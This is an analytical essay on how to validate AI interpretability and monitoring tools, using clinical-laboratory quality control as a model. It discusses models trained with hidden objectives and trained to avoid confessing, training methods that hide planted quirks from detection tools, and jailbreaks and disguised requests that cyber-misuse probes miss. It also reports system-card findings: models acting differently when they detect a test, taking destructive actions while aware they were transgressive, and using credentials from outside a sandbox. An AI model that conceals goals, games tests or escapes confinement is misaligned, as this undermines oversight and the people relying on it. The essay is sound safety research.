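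In the example, a translation model has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish, and every doctor in its training data is a man. The data therefore fit two readings: the neuron responds to doctors, or it responds to men. A researcher who registers the "doctor" reading has to predict that the neuron will respond to female doctors and not to male teachers. Without a registered prediction, the researcher could see the results first and pick whichever reading fits.

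Registering a plan would be easier if the field had a standard protocol. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with five dimensions, but describes the field's standards as still evolving.

External quality assessment, such as proficiency testing, is the strongest of these safeguards, because a laboratory can't adjust its method to values it doesn't know. It commonly scores a laboratory by

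*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and *σ* is the standard deviation the scheme allows. If a glucose sample has an assigned value of 5.0 mmol/L and *σ* is 0.2, a laboratory that reports 5.5 gets a *z* of 2.5. By convention, a score within 2 is satisfactory and one beyond 3 calls for action.

US rules require laboratories to treat proficiency-testing samples like patients' samples and forbid sending the test samples to another laboratory. Without these rules, the results would reflect a laboratory's best effort instead of its routine work. A blind audit can have the same problem if a company assigns its best researchers to it and has less time to examine ordinary releases.

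### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit of a language model, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Reward models stand in for human raters during training, and they can give high scores to bad responses. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these errors, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

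Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The tools included sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

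Blinding kept the teams from tuning their tools to the right answer, which is a great improvement on the usual practice. But the result is weak evidence of how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Either advantage might explain the difference.

Even if the four teams were a random sample of auditors, a success rate of three in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The result also comes from only one model, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the planted behaviour.

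### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench avoids the shortage of auditors by using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version constantly flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

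The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One had the model imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models.

The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most configurations, had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

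| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer. "Scaffolded" means another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without scaffolding, these three tools did no better than chat alone.

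None of the three most successful tools reads activations. The five tools that do are two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from middle layers into words, as if they came from the last layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents to imitate evasive answers. The rate stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations to do the same, and fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models penalised for confessing. The average effect over all 56 models was therefore close to zero. Much of this was due to steering towards honesty, which made models admit to faults they didn't have. The other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone.

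Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator often fails to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the SAE surfaced features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Better investigators may use the same tools more effectively, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 have appeared since.

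### Selection inside AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, trying nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering SAE features and 15 thresholds for the logit lens. Setting aside models for development is good practice, and they describe the tuning openly, but the headline success rates cover all 14 behaviours, including the six used for tuning.

All 12 development models had been trained to imitate evasive answers, and none had been penalised for confessing. Six of the 12 were in the only group where the activation-reading tools clearly helped. Selection could produce this pattern, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the other six were in a group where the tools made no difference, and the tuning used a quick substitute measure instead of the investigator's success rate. AuditBench includes results for every model, so a reader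 could recalculate the averages for the 44 models not used in tuning.

The paper's main example of a useful SAE also comes from a development model, one that expresses scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI. The investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with the SAE. Chance would produce so large a gain less than 1% of the time in a single comparison, but five tools and 56 models allow 280 comparisons. The SAE features concerned AI regulation and guided the investigator's questions, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the example can't show how often an SAE helps.

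A benchmark can also contain mistakes. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, they found that many models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. The cause was faulty training data, so they corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses with invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test. Laboratories likewise have to check reference materials before using them to judge a method.

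AuditBench is not an external quality assessment because the same group built the models, the tools and the investigator. The models and their behaviours are now public, so anyone can tune a tool on them. This makes AuditBench a good practice set, but an outside assessor would need other models whose behaviours remain secret.

The assessor should also include some models with nothing planted. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates correspond to sensitivity and do not measure false alarms. An investigator with ten guesses per run can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

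### Traces left by narrow training

Keeping the set of models secret would remove the effects of tuning, but the models would also have to be commutable with the ones auditors worry about. The Manchester study shows how easily a substitute can fail this requirement.

When the laboratory added purified platelet-derived growth factor to pig plasma, the protein stayed stable for a year at −80°C. In platelet-depleted plasma from cancer patients, its measured level fell by 35% to 82% within three months. The laboratory used a different type of assay for the patients' samples, which may explain part of the difference. Brookes and colleagues still conclude that the substitute samples did not predict the clinical situation well enough.

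A planted behaviour might be unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, each trained on a narrow topic such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran the original model and the trained one on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions:

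**δ** = average of (**a**ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹 − **a**ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ)

When Minder and colleagues translated **δ** into words, many of the words were about baking, even though the texts had nothing to do with cakes. They also added **δ** to the model's activations while it wrote, and the model produced text much like its training data.

An investigator based on GPT-5 identified at least the broad topic of the training in 91% of the models when it had information from their activations and could send five prompts. Without access to activations, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying the details was harder. Even with the activation information, the investigator earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

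Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training text was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by always biasing its predictions towards that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along **δ** with its value in the original model. Predictions on the training texts worsened in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

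They also found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, leaves little or no such trace. A tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting a side effect of the narrow training that a natural behaviour would not have.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models of about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until nearly all versions showed a given quirk about equally often.

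The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. The method that hid a quirk best from one tool was often not the one that hid it best from another, and the ranking of methods could change with the model or the quirk. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed the results little, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gaps between methods.

The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for one of the model's original training stages, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. Having a fresh model learn the quirk from another model's answers hid it even better. Activation oracles succeeded on these models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly.

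The two studies found different effects from a simple remedy, mixing unrelated texts into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten on the topic greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues added as much unrelated text as text on the topic, and the success of activation oracles fell in two of eight cases, rose in two and hardly changed in four.

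One possible reason is that mixing also weakened the planted belief in Minder and colleagues' models, most of all in the Llama model. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, so their comparison is better evidence about mixing itself. But they also used different tools and kinds of training, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a model organism should keep the original model's general abilities and natural writing style. They re-examined models that earlier researchers had trained to use a hidden rule for yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some could no longer explain their decisions, because they had been trained to answer with a single word. An auditor can't learn about the rule by asking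 such a model for its reasons, but a realistic model's answer might have revealed something.

Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens found more traces of the quirk in those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This doesn't prove that losing knowledge hides a quirk, since the training method could affect both the knowledge and the traces. Wang and colleagues found a similar link when they retrained 80 of the yes/no models with the same rules and a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most.

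Their remedy is to move the trained model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ + *q* *W*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹

The model keeps all of its new training at *q* = 1 and none at *q* = 0. A researcher looks for a value in between that preserves the behaviour with less damage.

Wang and colleagues also count a model as more natural if its activations reveal less about its training. This is sensible when what they reveal is an artefact, but it risks circularity, because a researcher who discards every model that one tool can read ensures that the tool will do badly. Szablewski and colleagues recommend copied models as hard test cases, which is useful as long as nobody assumes that harder cases are more realistic.

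### How to test whether a planted behaviour is commutable

Chemists test commutability by measuring patients' samples and the reference material with two methods. If method B's results are 95% to 105% of method A's on patients' samples but 130% on the reference material, the material isn't commutable for these two methods.

The same experiment on AI models would compare two tools on natural and planted versions of one behaviour. It could begin with flattery, which ordinary training can produce and people can confirm from a model's answers. It can't begin with silent deception because researchers have no confirmed natural cases of it.

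If an SAE and an activation oracle were about equally good at finding natural flattery but differed greatly on planted flattery, models with planted flattery would be poor substitutes for natural flatterers. If the two tools compared similarly on both kinds of model, that would support testing them with planted flattery, but not with planted deception. Researchers would also need to match how often the natural and planted models flatter, because a stronger behaviour is generally easier to find.

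### The validation steps a blind audit allows

An auditor can lock the tool, register the criteria and estimate precision by repeating the investigation. An outside body that planted the behaviours would know which ones were present, so it could run proficiency tests, which aren't possible for natural deception. If the set included some untouched models, the body could measure false alarms as well as misses. The objection about adjustment by evaluators is therefore a good criticism of much current practice, but developers could largely answer it by submitting locked tools to such tests.

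The resulting sensitivity applies only to behaviours planted in similar ways. An auditor can't yet convert it into the chance of finding a behaviour that arose in ordinary training, or even say whether it overestimates or underestimates that chance. Planting behaviours with several training methods shows how much the estimate varies, but the sensitivity for behaviours from ordinary training could still fall outside that range.

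## Misuse probes and pre-release audits: how many uses an error rate needs

A blind audit produces one result per model, while a probe that screens a chatbot's prompts can produce millions a day. The objection that interpretability tools are used too little to produce error statistics might apply to audits but not to probes. But heavy use alone doesn't give a probe a reliable error rate, because very few of the prompts it screens may be misuse.

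### Control charts in the laboratory

Before using a new batch of control material, a clinical laboratory typically measures it about 20 times on different days and calculates the mean and standard deviation. It then plots each day's control results on a chart with warning lines two standard deviations from the mean and action lines three standard deviations from it.

When a control result falls more than three standard deviations from the mean, the laboratory usually stops reporting patients' results until someone finds the cause. If nothing is wrong and the errors are normally distributed, 0.27% of control results fall that far out. Stopping at two standard deviations would be impractical because, with two controls per run, about 9% of runs would have at least one control outside the limit by chance.

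The wider limit is slow to detect moderate errors. If a fault shifts all readings by two standard deviations, each control has a 16% chance of exceeding that limit. A laboratory that runs two controls a day has a 29% chance of noticing the fault each day. It can raise this to 41% by also stopping when both controls are more than two standard deviations out on the same side. Another common rule, stopping after ten successive results on one side of the mean, helps detect small, persistent shifts.

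The lines are uncertain at first because a standard deviation estimated from 20 results could easily be 25–30% too low or too high. Laboratories therefore recalculate it as they collect more results.

A control chart shows whether a method has changed. It can't reveal a bias that was already present when the laboratory calculated the mean, or an error that affects one patient's sample, such as interference from a drug. It can also miss a shift if the control material isn't commutable, as happened with the creatinine reagent in Nanjing. And it doesn't show how many patients were misdiagnosed. To count them, someone has to find out which patients had the disease, including those who tested negative.

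### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tool gives the right answer in *n* independent uses. Its error rate *p* may still be well above zero, since a tool that errs 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting through ten uses without a mistake. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent uses, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
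|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a tool makes no errors in *n* uses, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30. A single error raises the bound to 39% for ten uses and 1.6% for 300. A developer who finds one error and wants a bound of 1% needs about 470 uses.

Only harmless prompts count towards *n* for the false-positive rate, and only misuse counts for the miss rate. If a million prompts include ten confirmed cases of misuse and the probe catches all ten, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

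### Probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Detecting these requests is a hard test of selectivity because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

A prompt produces one activation vector per token, and the probe has to turn them into one score. The simplest design scores each token and takes the average. Suppose an attacker hides a 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. If the request's tokens score 10 and the others score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

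An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a large number of harmless tokens can still outweigh a harmful request. A design called MultiMax instead uses only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores. This prevents dilution, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm, and longer prompts contain more of them. One version of MultiMax flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

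Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design, which takes a weighted average over every run of ten successive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They trained it on 3,175 examples, none of them long, because including long prompts made training about 22 times as expensive. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data.

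| Test set | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
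| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in long code | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted total** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The selected probe largely solved the problem of long prompts without training on any. It still missed a quarter of the conversations that gradually turned malicious and over 40% of the requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Flash, which reads the prompt as text, missed about a fifth of the rewritten requests, so disguised requests are a problem for both kinds of classifier. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

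The weighted total depends on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. Errors on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on security-related prompts 2. With these weights, Flash does better than the selected probe. An earlier draft gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and the probe (0.88%) then did better than Flash (1.32%). Kramár and colleagues publish both versions. A laboratory makes the same kind of judgement when it defines a test's intended use.

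The test sets also differ greatly in size. The paper lists about 33,000 ordinary prompts, enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.7% to within about 0.1 percentage points. But the published rates for legitimate security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the reported 11.5% is probably 7 out of 61, and the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. The rates for requests hidden in long code similarly imply 231 test prompts rather than the 1,718 listed. Most of the original set overlapped with the training data, and removing the overlap probably explains the difference.

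The probe's main advantage is cost. It reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Flash check every prompt. A company can also use both, relying on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sending only uncertain prompts to Flash. One such combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

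Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the "successful deployment" of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. But the probes' error rates come from test sets, which contain a far higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is misuse, and that a probe detects 80% of misuse with a false-positive rate of 1%. A million prompts then include 100 cases of misuse, of which the probe flags 80. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 harmless prompts. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is

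80 / (80 + 9,999) = 0.8%

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%. Even catching all 100 cases would raise the share of correct flags to only 1%. At the same assumed rate of misuse, about 1.3% of the selected Gemini probe's flags would be correct, based on its results on short prompts.

A company that blocked every flagged prompt would therefore mostly block legitimate users. A probe with these error rates can still help select prompts for a more resource-intensive check. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the intended use, and a validation report that gives only the false-positive and detection rates omits the prevalence needed to decide.

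### Anthropic's probe on live traffic

Anthropic has tested such a cascade on real users' traffic. Its original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to detect requests for help with dangerous weapons. On a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could have been from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The system also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

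Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made a linear probe the first stage. It uses activations from every layer and updates its score as the model writes, averaging over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines the two:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

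Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. On its own, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks.

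From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it intervene. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

The paper compares this with the original system's 0.38%, but most of the improvement didn't come from the probe. A later version of the original system refused 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced the amount of computation, to about an eighth of what the two-stage system needed.

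The refusal rate sets an upper bound on the false-positive rate. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Calculating this bound requires no labeled prompts, and heavy traffic makes it very precise.

### Why traffic does not reveal missed cases

Reviewing only the flagged prompts can't show what share of misuse a system misses. Suppose the system flags 500 of a million prompts, and reviewers find 80 of the flags to be correct. It caught 80% of the misuse if there were 100 cases, but only 8% if there were 1,000. The flags look the same in both cases because any missed misuse is among the 999,500 prompts that nobody examined.

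A control chart of the daily number of flags would not solve this. With an average of 500 flags a day, random variation alone gives a standard deviation of about 22, so action lines three standard deviations from the mean would be at roughly 433 and 567. If a new jailbreak halved the number of correct flags from 80 to 40, the total would fall to 460, which is still inside the lines. Averaging over ten days would make the drop detectable if nothing else changed, but the number of false alarms also changes as users find new uses for the model.

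Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, for example. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That may well be true, but the drop in blocks can't confirm it, because it could result from fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Confirming it requires tests with known attacks.

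Companies can look for misses by reviewing unflagged prompts, but random sampling is inefficient. If 20 cases of misuse remain among 999,500 unflagged prompts, reviewers need to read about 139,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

In a cascade, a better place to look for missed cases is among the prompts that the probe escalates and the second stage clears. In Anthropic's system, the probe would escalate 55,000 prompts out of a million, and the second stage would clear about 54,500 of those. If 15 of the 20 missed cases were among the cleared prompts, reviewers would need to read only about 9,900 of them. But this would not uncover the other five, which the probe scored low and which probably differ most from its training data.

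A company could also mix known harmful prompts into the traffic, much as a laboratory runs controls with patients' samples. With 300 varied prompts, it could estimate the detection rate fairly well for attacks of the same kinds. But real attackers look for prompts that the system doesn't catch, so a set of old attacks becomes less commutable over time.

Red-teaming is closer to real misuse because the attackers adapt, but even a large effort may yield few events. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe led to only one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system.

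The new system's rate is less than a third of the old system's, but it is based on a single success. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The attempts also aren't independent, since attackers build on what they learn. The results also depend on who the attackers are. The paid red-teamers did not find a universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions) that got fully detailed answers from the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

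### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, usually at release. Anthropic's cards are the best public record of interpretability tools in pre-release audits. A recurring question in them is whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists this "evaluation awareness" among the subjects of its alignment assessment. In the slightly earlier Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had already suppressed a direction associated with this awareness, and the model misbehaved more.

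In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another. It also repeated the suppression experiment. Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere.

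The card offers two explanations for the effect the intervention measured. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or thinking about whether it is in a test might be part of how it recognises misuse. The intervention didn't settle which is right, though Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out.

With the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic moved from experiments towards routine monitoring. The card has a section on "recurring methods" and another on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, an automated pipeline sampled training transcripts and used SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness. Anthropic used the same white-box probing (examining a model's internals) for the Opus 4.7 card.

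In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. Anyone who reads the transcript can see the actions, but the claim about awareness depends entirely on the interpretability tools. The card also introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness.

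By November, Anthropic could compare models using a procedure described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of the test to something it chose to do. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

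Asking the same question of four models is real progress towards error statistics. But these percentages are rates of positive readings, not error rates, and the true shares could be quite different. Suppose the procedure gives a high score to 90% of transcripts in which awareness affected the model's choice and to 20% of the others. The true share for Mythos 5.2 would then be

(0.43 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 33%

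If the two rates were 60% and 5% instead, the true share would be 69%. Both pairs of rates are invented, and choosing between them would require transcripts with known answers.

cheema's main complaint is that the card says little about how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a company deciding on a release needs to know how the model will behave when it doesn't suspect a test. The earlier suppression experiments addressed that more directly, despite their ambiguity.

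### Thirteen releases in a year

Anthropic released at least 13 models from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 a year later, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one because they share an underlying model. If it had judged each model with the same unchanged tool, and all 13 verdicts had proved right, the upper bound on the tool's error rate would be 21%. At that pace, it would take 23 years without an error to lower the bound to 1%.

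Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the releases are independent, although many are upgrades of one another, and that someone eventually learns the right answer. It also combines the error rates for safe and unsafe models. If 12 of the 13 models were safe, only one would test whether the tool detects unsafe models.

Within an audit, a tool may produce thousands of readings, and researchers can check some of them against visible behaviour. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they were not supposed to leave. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. That is about 700 confirmed cases for Mythos 5 and about 56 for Mythos 5.2. Researchers could use these cases to estimate the error rates of a probe designed to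 predict such escapes from activations.

They could not apply those rates to the verdict on whether a model is safe to release, because predicting what the model does in one scenario is a different use of the tool. A tool can predict behavior in each scenario well while the model conceals something that none of the scenarios brings out.

### When errors can be pooled

Combining results from several models or tools would provide more data. Laboratories combine results when they compare hospitals that use the same assay, but they would not combine the errors of two troponin assays that detect different forms of the protein.

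Pooling results from different tools can hide an unreliable one. If tool A makes no errors in 270 uses and tool B makes six in 30, the pooled error rate is 2%, but anyone relying on tool B faces an error rate of about 20%.

Combining models has a less obvious problem, because readings from one model tend to be right or wrong together. Survey statisticians handle such clustering with an effective sample size:

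*n*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of readings, *m* is the number from each model, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on the same model. With 1,000 transcripts from each of 13 models and a correlation of only 0.1, the 13,000 readings carry about as much information as 129 independent ones. A million transcripts per model would raise this only to 130. Beyond a certain point, learning more about how a tool performs on new models requires testing it on more models.

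Small samples also can't show whether pooling results across models is justified. A tool might make no errors in ten uses on one model and three in ten on another. Even if the error rates were equal, all three errors would fall on the same model 21% of the time. Failing to find a significant difference in samples this small therefore doesn't show that the models are alike.

Pooling must be justified by how the tool works. At a minimum, the tool should be locked, the question and the type of label should be the same, and the positive controls should respond on every model. A misuse probe can meet these conditions fairly well across versions of a model if the developer resets its threshold after each update, because the labels describe the prompts. Pooling is much harder to justify for evaluation awareness, because the quantity itself may differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson found failures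 when moving the same procedure between four models, so similarity should not be the default assumption.

### The validation steps open to probes and audits

A company running a misuse probe can set an acceptable false-positive rate, measure the actual rate precisely, monitor it daily, and stop or adjust the probe when the rate changes. It can also estimate how well the probe detects known types of attack. It can't yet measure what share of real misuse the probe misses, because it doesn't know how much misuse there is. The objection about infrequent use is therefore wrong about false positives. For misses, the company lacks enough confirmed cases of misuse, rather than enough uses of the probe.

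For a pre-release audit, a developer can fix the question and procedure in advance, run controls, repeat readings and measure errors on behaviour that others can observe. Blind audits of many models with planted behaviours could also bound the error rate for such behaviours. But the developer can't attach a useful error rate to the conclusion that a particular model is safe, or keep a control chart of such conclusions. The objection is correct for that use, and at about a dozen releases a year it will remain so for a long time.

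The objection matters much less when a tool only suggests where to look. If an SAE feature leads an auditor to suspect that a model cheats on impossible tasks, the auditor can give the model such tasks and check whether it cheats. A false lead wastes some time, but if the test confirms the suspicion, the finding no longer depends on the SAE's error rate. Finding no leads, however, is evidence of safety only if the auditor also knows how often the tool misses something.
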